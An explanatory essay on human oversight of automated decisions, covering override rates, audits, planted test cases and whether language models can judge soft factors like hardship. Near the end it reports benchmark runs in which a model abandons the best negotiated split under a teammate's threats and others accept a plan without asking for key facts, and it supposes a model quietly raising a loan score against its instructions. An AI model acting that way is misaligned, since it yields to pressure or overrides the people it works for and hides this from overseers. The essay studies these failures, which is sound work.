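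One answer is to present the risk and the hardship in the same form. The bank could show the risk as "moderate", which throws away information, or ask the officer to rate hardship from 0 to 10, which can make a rough impression look like a measurement. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, a summary of the research, reports the researchers' advice to stress the size of any factor that has no number. For example, the file could say that the family would run out of money for food in the last week of most months, which is harder to overlook than "severe".

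### What an override rate can show

Operators may also stop judging altogether. In a *nominal review*, a person formally approves each result without contributing anything to it. The law may require meaningful involvement, but an agency needs a way to check for it. Many people look first at the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that operators reject.

The best-known figure is probably from Spain, where police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone reported for domestic violence will attack again. The victim's protection depends on the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas, the organisation behind the audit, concluded in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the decision was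 "being left to an algorithm". But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do now.

A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a 2022 case in Madrid in which the VioGén software rated a woman's risk as low. The police accepted the rating and gave her no further protection. Seven weeks later, the man they had held for one night killed her. According to the same report, VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. Nobody can tell from one case whether a more attentive officer would have raised the score.

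Nor does the 95% figure settle the matter. An override rate depends on three things: how often the aid is wrong ($e$), how many of its errors the operators correct ($d$), and how often they reverse a recommendation that was right ($f$). The rate is

$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the aid's recommendation in 5% of them. In the first, the aid is wrong 50 times, and the officers correct all 50 errors. In the second, the aid is wrong 300 times, and the officers correct 30 of those errors, miss 270, and wrongly override 20 correct recommendations. Both offices report 50 overrides, so an auditor who knows only the override rate $r$ can't tell that the first office caught every error and the second missed 90% of them.

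A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either. The bail judges overrode their software often, and mostly for the worse. Operators may also use their freedom to override for their employer's benefit. EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

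From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Advisers could override the result, but according to EDPS they had too many clients, too little training and no clear rules about when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A low override rate in such an office mostly reflects what management allows.

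Yet some advisers did use their judgement, at a stage that an override log would not record. The software calculated its result from a computer-based interview, and the adviser chose which answers to enter. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an article about the system, found that choosing the answers took a great deal of discretion and that no legal rules guided it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many advisers treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit the client. An adviser who enters answers that lead to the group they think is right has no need to override the result. This may help the client, but it hides the adviser's judgement from anyone reviewing the decision.

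*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems with a definition that judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. According to the paper, badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Harm is much harder to count than overrides, though, so an agency also needs to look at how its operators work.

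### Naming what the aid leaves out

Explanations of an aid's recommendations can backfire, although designers often add them to counter over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment cited by EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. An explanation also covers only the factors that went into the score, so a pilot could learn from it why Hanover came first, but nothing about the traffic. Seventeen of the pilots asked what exactly the aid took into account, while only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport.

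Listing what the aid ignores would therefore help, but the list has to be specific. A general warning failed in the simulator, where every pilot had heard that the AI considered only what was in the table. A line beside the recommendation, such as "Not checked: other flights diverting to Hanover", might work better, though nobody has tested this in a cockpit. The closest evidence is the demand-forecasting experiment, in which errors fell by a quarter once participants knew which features the software used.

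Such a list takes up space, and six pilots already found the table overwhelming. People will stop reading a list of 30 items. The aid could instead show two or three items relevant to the emergency, such as traffic when an airport closes or the treatment available at the nearest hospital when a passenger is ill. Designers could find these items in incident reports and in the reasons operators have given for past overrides.

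Since no list will be complete, one pilot suggested an extra column that crews could fill in themselves. A first officer could write "busy?" beside Hanover, and the doubt would appear in the same table as the fuel and the wind. Filling it in is easy on a quiet flight, but a crew with a failed engine won't want to type. The column also doesn't help a pilot who hasn't thought of the traffic, so it works best together with the list.

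A bank could learn more from the column than an airline could, because it has many more cases. If its officers keep typing "seasonal work", the bank learns that its software lacks an important factor and can consider adding it. But if the bank makes the column compulsory, it should expect officers to type "none" often.

### Asking for the operator's view first

Another remedy, which several pilots suggested, is to withhold the recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement. One pilot compared this to good practice in the cockpit, where the captain avoids naming a favourite airport first because the first officer will probably just agree.

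Earlier research supports having people make an initial decision before they see the recommendation. According to Zhang and colleagues, this reduces over-reliance, but people dislike working this way and get no help while forming their own view. The delay may be acceptable for a loan decision but not in an emergency. The EDPS likewise recommends an initial judgement only for tasks that are not time-sensitive.

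In a milder version, the system asks people for their plan and then comments on it. In an experiment by Zhang and Reicherts, participants chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One AI assistant recommended funds directly, while the other first asked participants for their plan and reasons, then gave feedback. Participants who used the second assistant built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and seemed to feel more responsible for the result. However, participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. Writing out their reasons took effort, the direct recommendations offered more new ideas, and people who had already settled on a plan found it hard to fit in late suggestions.

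It would take a loan officer less effort to rate only the soft factors before seeing the score than to guess the risk as well. If she later changed her assessment of a family's hardship, the file would show that she did so after seeing the score.

Hints interrupt people less than these methods. All the pilots accepted hints, though some rejected recommendations, and hints during normal flight helped pilots to plan ahead. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots who had only hints used a plan they had already prepared. Of the eight who had both hints and recommendations, six used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had already made. This group decided 82 seconds faster on average than the group with only recommendations, although the difference was only marginally significant. The advantage was less clear after the engine failure, when pilots spent several minutes securing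 the engine and the aircraft had flown further before they chose an airport.

The red cells show that hints can have drawbacks. A designer could reserve red for values beyond a published limit and mark lesser concerns in a neutral colour. Seven pilots stressed that highlights must make sense to be useful, so designers would be wise to let pilots review the colours before the aid goes into service.

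A tool for pathologists uses hints differently. It directs them to the parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing the software's assessment of whether there is one. Because the software analyses the whole image and its developers set it to mark too much rather than too little, a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked areas can be fairly confident about the rest. A pilot who sees no red cell beside Hanover can't draw the same conclusion, because the aid hasn't analysed the traffic.

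### Planting test cases

Airports can measure screeners' attention directly with *Threat Image Projection*. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. EDPS recommends similar checks for people who supervise automated decisions but gives no figures on how much the checks improve performance.

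A bank could plant files in which the score looks good but a letter mentions that the applicant's employer is about to close. The proportion of these files that an officer catches estimates $d$ in the formula above. Files with a sound recommendation would give an estimate of $f$. With both estimates, the bank could tell the two invented offices apart, which it could not do from the override rate.

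Estimating detection rates takes a fair number of cases. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted problems, her true rate could be between about 39% and 78%. That is too imprecise to rank her against a colleague, but a bank can pool the results of a whole office. Planted files also take time away from real applicants, and someone has to make sure no planted file leads to a real payment. Officers may learn to look only for closing factories, so the problems have to vary. An airline would have to run such tests in a simulator.

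Soft factors need a different kind of test, because the bank has no correct decision to compare the officers' decisions with. If a planted file describes a family that would struggle to pay for food, the bank can only check whether officers noticed the problem and gave a reason for their decision. If it scored the decisions themselves, it would only train officers to agree with whoever wrote the test.

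### Signs an auditor can look for

No single sign proves that operators have stopped judging, and most have an innocent explanation that an auditor can check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators almost never depart from the aid, even where it lacks important data | The missing data rarely change the right answer | Ask independent experts to decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation |
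| Simple and complicated cases take the same few seconds | Operators studied the files earlier | Look at when they opened the documents |
| Case notes repeat the aid's own reasons | The cases were routine | Search the notes for facts that the aid did not have |
| An override needs a manager's approval, but agreement needs nothing | Overrides carry more risk in this line of work | Ask staff about overrides they considered and dropped |
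| Operators cannot name anything the aid ignores | They are new | Ask experienced colleagues the same question |

The sample in the first row should include extra cases in which the aid was unsure, and enough people from each group the aid might treat badly. The EDPS notes that sampling usually finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. Sampling is therefore useful for assessing the reviewers, but it is a poor substitute for reviewing.

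The fourth row deserves particular attention because it is easy to check. An auditor can sit at an operator's desk and count the steps needed to agree or disagree with the system. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form, two signatures and a conversation with a manager, busy people will agree more often than they should, however well they were trained.

In a more demanding check, an auditor prepares two versions of a loan file that differ in one respect. Both have the same income, debts and risk score, but one includes a letter about a disabled child whose care costs are about to rise. The auditor assigns the versions to officers at random. Suppose 100 officers see each version, and about 70 in each group approve the loan. Those who had the letter may have read it and decided that it should not count, or they may never have opened it. The auditor should be able to tell which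 from their notes. If hardly any of them mention the child, the bank's policy leaves hardship to its officers, but in practice few of them are assessing it.

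## When AI systems can assess soft factors themselves

In the auditor's test, officers had to read the letter about the disabled child because the bank's software could not use it. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read that letter, as well as a caseworker's notes, an interview transcript, or the word "busy?" that a first officer typed beside Hanover. A South African grant applicant could explain in one sentence that a deposit was a cousin's contribution to a funeral, and software could take that into account. Many criteria were soft only because nobody had turned them into a number, and developers can now use a model to produce one.

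People who conclude that operators can therefore hand over their soft factors are usually making three claims at once:

- *Extraction*: the model can find the factor in what people write or say, and record it.
- *Judgement*: the model can assess how serious or important the factor is as well as a person can.
- *Authority*: the model's assessment should settle the matter.

Claims that a model can find soft factors, that it can rate them well, and that it has the right to decide on them each need their own support. A model might find every mention of a sick child in 10,000 letters and still rate the families' hardship badly. Even if it rated the hardship well, that would not give it the right to decide how much hardship a bank may cause.

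### Getting the information out of people

The best evidence on extraction comes from job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a field experiment with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, looked at a standardised test and decided whom to hire. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, the researchers randomised 67,056 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer.

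Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. The number who started work and the number who stayed at least a month both rose by 18%, so people who started were about as likely to last a month as before. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity, so the recruiters seem to have found more suitable people without lowering their standards. Professional recruiters had not expected this, according to the study's 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

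The transcripts suggest this is because the AI's interviews brought out more information relevant to hiring. They were more structured and varied less than the recruiters' interviews, but the AI still responded to what each applicant said. When many people conduct the same interview, some forget a question or run out of time, and the person who reads the result can't tell whether a weak result is due to the applicant or the interview.

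eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports drawbacks. Technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, applicants found the voice less natural, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review the results. The study covers only one firm and one kind of job, in which talking to strangers is much of the work, so its results might not hold for an interview about a family's debts.

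In this experiment a machine collected the information and people combined it, the reverse of Einhorn's study of biopsies. Nobody tested whether a formula would have used the transcripts better than the recruiters did, although the research since Meehl suggests it might have.

Language models show a similar gap between finding something and judging it when they assess written material. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three people and three language models assessed the same legal reasoning. The models matched the people's labels 96% to 98% of the time on whether an element occurred in the text. But when they scored quality, the closest model had a correlation of only 0.33 with the people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The three models agreed well with one another, so an office that checked one model against another would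 have been falsely reassured.

Extraction alone could still help an overworked office a great deal. Suppose the official who has to approve 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day finds a letter in each file that takes four minutes to read. Reading them all would take 20 hours. If she did nothing else all day, she could read 105. If 30 of the 300 letters mention something that should change the decision, she would find about 10 of them. A model that flagged 27 of the 30, along with 27 letters that turned out not to matter, would leave her with 54 letters, which would take 3.6 hours to read. She would see 27 of the important letters instead of about 10, and she would still make every decision herself. She would miss the other three unless she also read a few unflagged letters at random.

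### Judging as well as a person

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a University of Chicago study, tested whether a model responds to the same things as a judge. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

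*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while judges had done the opposite. The researchers then tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

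Posner described a follow-up in an April 2026 lecture, which University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. This time, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors of fact and law, while the AI models applied the rules correctly every time.

The experiments don't establish that experienced judges have a dependable skill for knowing when to let sympathy count that a model would need to copy. The follow-up built on an experiment in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy influenced them. The two cases were very different, so both results may be right.

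Whether the model's consistency is a strength depends on how much discretion the rule allows. A judge who favours the likeable party when a statute settles the question is making a mistake, but if the statute gives the judge discretion, never responding to circumstances is a failure to use it. Posner made the second point by noting that law students are formalists too, and asking his audience whether they would want students as judges. Likewise, a lender wants to apply its minimum income requirement identically to everyone but judge hardship case by case.

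Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this kind of balancing by comparing three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, but remained far more rigid than people. This is a serious weakness in assessing soft factors, which usually consists of weighing one consideration against another.

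The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced with much more capable ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do, so the same test is worth running on one.

Feeling, or something resembling it, also influenced the older models' output. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) covers five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. A person's prestige influenced these models less than it influences people, but they showed more of the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to think better of someone's character because somebody has wronged them. A model with this bias might rate an applicant as more dependable because her last employer had cheated her.

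An invented example shows how consistency can count both for and against a model. Suppose a bank's board agrees on hardship ratings from 0 to 10 for a sample of families, and then asks its officers and a model to rate the same families. The officers' ratings are right on average, but scatter around the board's with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model's ratings scatter by only 0.5 points, but are 1.5 points too low on average. For each, the average squared error is

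$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{spread}^2$$

This gives $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$ for the officers and $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$ for the model, so the model is closer to the board overall. If the board notices the bias, it can add 1.5 points to every rating and reduce the model's error to 0.25, but it has no such easy correction for the officers.

If nobody notices, however, the model will underrate nearly every family. One officer might be too harsh and a colleague too generous, but their disagreement would at least alert a manager. Copies of one model will mostly agree, so a manager would get little warning. For the same reason, running a model ten times is no substitute for a panel of people, whose disagreement can reveal that a criterion is value-laden.

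Other comparisons are more favorable to the models. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, had a small OpenAI model grade written solutions. Its grades correlated at 0.76 with the average grade from human reviewers who did not know who had written each solution, and it disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other. But its agreement with people about whether the result was correct was lower for solutions written by AI (0.62) than for those written by people (0.76). This could matter to a bank, because many applicants will use a chatbot to write their letters.

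With correlations as far apart as 0.33 and 0.76, a bank can't assume that a model that performs well elsewhere will also assess hardship well. It has to test the model on the bank's own criterion by comparing its assessments with those of a panel of experienced officers. Where there is an outcome such as repayment, the bank can instead compare marginal cases, as it would to test its officers' overrides.

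### Advice in the cockpit

Pilot B2 wanted an aid that could judge how serious an emergency was. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *LeRAAT* by connecting GPT-4o to a flight simulator. When a warning sounds or the pilot asks for help, the software collects the flight data, the aircraft's failure messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. It then finds the ten most relevant passages in manuals and other documents. GPT-4o uses this information to write its advice. Pilots can ask follow-up questions, and they make the final decision.

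Three professional pilots tried the aid in two scenarios. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The aid identified a possible leak and listed airports in order of priority. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the approach to Seattle in poor weather. The aid made the kind of trade-off B2 had asked for, advising the pilot to land although the brakes and flight controls were not working fully, because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air.

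All three pilots liked the way the aid brought the options together. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster, but the researchers did not offer speed as a measure of success, and three pilots are too few to show whether the advice was good. The pilots also wanted the aid to include official notices, such as those about runway closures. Garmin's Autoland does not check these notices either. A more fluent aid can have the same gap, and pilots may be less likely to notice it, because a paragraph of sensible advice has no empty column to show that something is missing.

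In principle, a language model could deal with missing facts by asking for them. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of teamwork in which one task tests whether a model does this. A jet with engine trouble has to land at one of three zones, Alpha, Bravo or Charlie. The model works with three teammates, and each of the four holds one private fact. The ground liaison recommends Bravo, which has fire and medical cover. He also has a report that Bravo's runway is flooded, but shares it only if someone asks about Bravo.

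The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro chose Alpha, the only safe zone, when it had every fact, but it failed all six runs when the facts were divided among a team. In the published transcript, it ruled out Charlie based on its own fact, a strong crosswind, and then agreed to Bravo without asking the liaison what he knew. The pilots who accepted Hanover without asking about traffic made much the same mistake.

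Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed all six runs. It also leaned towards Bravo at first, but it asked the other teammates for news and then asked the liaison directly. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of all the tasks that depended on a teammate's information, compared with 30% for models whose weights anyone can download. Failing to ask is therefore a weakness of particular models, and a buyer can test for it. However, the teammates were scripts and other models, and real colleagues may volunteer more or explain themselves less clearly.

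In one of the benchmark's tasks, teammates pool clues to work out who caused a car crash. Every leading model named the right driver when the team cooperated, but models did so in only 20% of runs when a teammate became upset and went quiet. Models may have similar trouble with soft factors that people reveal only in conversation, since a family ashamed of its debts, for example, may also go quiet.

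The other result comes from a test in which leading models negotiated with a teammate over supplies, aiming for the split worth most to both sides together. They always found that split when they worked alone with the facts, but reached it in only 14% of runs when the teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. In one run, the teammate claimed water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, then gave it up when the teammate threatened to walk away.

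GPT-4o ignored sympathy in a written case file, where nobody could argue with it. A lender that lets applicants talk to a model would have to test it with applicants who plead. Otherwise, the most insistent applicants may get the best ratings.

### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should "exercise good judgment" where their instructions do not address a situation, but remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, the developers who build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both.

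OpenAI does not want its models to decide for themselves which instructions deserve to be obeyed, and its worry is about authority. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company reasons that if it trained them to do so by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Suppose a bank instructs a model to score applications on income and debts, and one applicant's letter mentions a disabled child, which the instructions don't cover. Under OpenAI's approach, the model should presumably infer what the bank would want and point out the letter to the officer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which favours judgement over strict rules, suggests a similar response. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control first and would have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed it might stop and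 report that it could not score the file properly. Quietly raising the score to help the applicant would be hard to justify under either OpenAI's approach or Microsoft's.

The bank counts as the developer in OpenAI's scheme, so it can also settle the matter in advance, for example by instructing the model to report any sign of hardship but never rate it. The applicant has no such power when only the bank's staff use the model. Newsroom America reports that the Spec's value of "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, but this does not give them a say. A legislature or the bank's board would have to give them one.

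These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A bank would be unwise to rely on a published principle to decide a difficult case, such as that of a family that can only just afford its repayments.

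### Which reasons for leaving a factor to people remain

Better models weaken some reasons for leaving a factor to people much more than others.

| Reason for leaving the factor to a person | Example | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured it | Whether a deposit was income | It can read the explanation, and an agency can check a sample of its answers |
| Its importance depends on the context | A familiar airport at night | It can take account of the context it is given or thinks to ask about |
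| People disagree about values | How much hardship is too much | It can apply a standard, but somebody with authority has to choose the standard |
| Someone owes the person an answer | Refusing a family a loan | It can prepare the explanation, but an officer still has to stand behind it |

The first two rows concern ability, so an airline or agency should retest the model on one factor at a time. A model that reads deposit explanations well may still be poor at noticing that an applicant has gone quiet. The last two rows concern authority and responsibility. They cover Moor's ban on letting computers set basic priorities and the part of Weizenbaum's objection that Moor did not answer.

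One argument for letting AI systems assess soft factors is that officials often lack the time to do so. An official with 84 seconds per file does not weigh a family's hardship, whatever the policy says, so keeping hardship out of the software can mean that nobody assesses it. A model can read every letter and recognise some of the unexpected circumstances that used to require a person. For example, a model that reads the doctor's note can take account of the professor's broken leg, which Meehl's formula had no way to include. The model may find too many exceptions, as clinicians do, but a bank can measure and correct this.

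People who want AI systems to assess soft factors can also answer much of the worry about authority. A board that sets a minimum income for software to apply could also write a standard for hardship, check how a model rates 200 realistic families, and adopt the model once its ratings match the board's own views. Officers would no longer assess hardship, but people would still have chosen the standard, and it would be the same for every family.

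The reply is that a board knows what it has approved when it sets an income limit of $2,000 a month, but a standard in words leaves much more open. If the board approves the phrase "unreasonable hardship" and a model to interpret it, it knows only how the model treated the 200 families in the test, and the next family may be unlike any of them. John Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model has become an exercise of legal judgement. Pruss and Allen similarly argue that judges who use models to find the ordinary meaning of legal texts still make discretionary choices. If they are right, a supplier could change the bank's hardship policy overnight by updating its model, without anyone at the bank voting for the change. The board can reduce this risk by repeating the test after each update.

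Others would leave soft factors to people even if a model's ratings were perfect. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a system which accurately predicted a good judge's decision would still reach it through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not through the reasons a valid decision requires. This repeats Weizenbaum's complaint, and Moor's reply applies here too. Afrouzi's description of how models work also looks less convincing when they apply a legal rule to a new case without error.

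Posner's reason is harder to answer with a better model. When a case is so close that it could go either way, he said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A family refused by an officer can ask her to reconsider, complain to her manager and, if a public agency employs her, vote against the people who wrote her instructions. An AI system's decision may be just as accurate without giving the family these options. But this is a reason to leave only the close cases to a person, and most of an office's cases are not close.

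People on both sides could accept using a model to check human ratings. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes Posner's suggestion that AI could flag exams where its grade differs sharply from the professor's, so that the professor looks again. Similarly, a bank could have its officer rate a family's hardship first and then compare her rating with a model's. If she gave 3 out of 10 and the model gave 8, she would reread the file and might find a letter she had missed. The officer would still be responsible for the decision, and the bank would collect the evidence it needs to judge the model. The comparison would not reveal files that both had misread in the same way, so the bank would still need a second person to read a few of the files on which they agreed.
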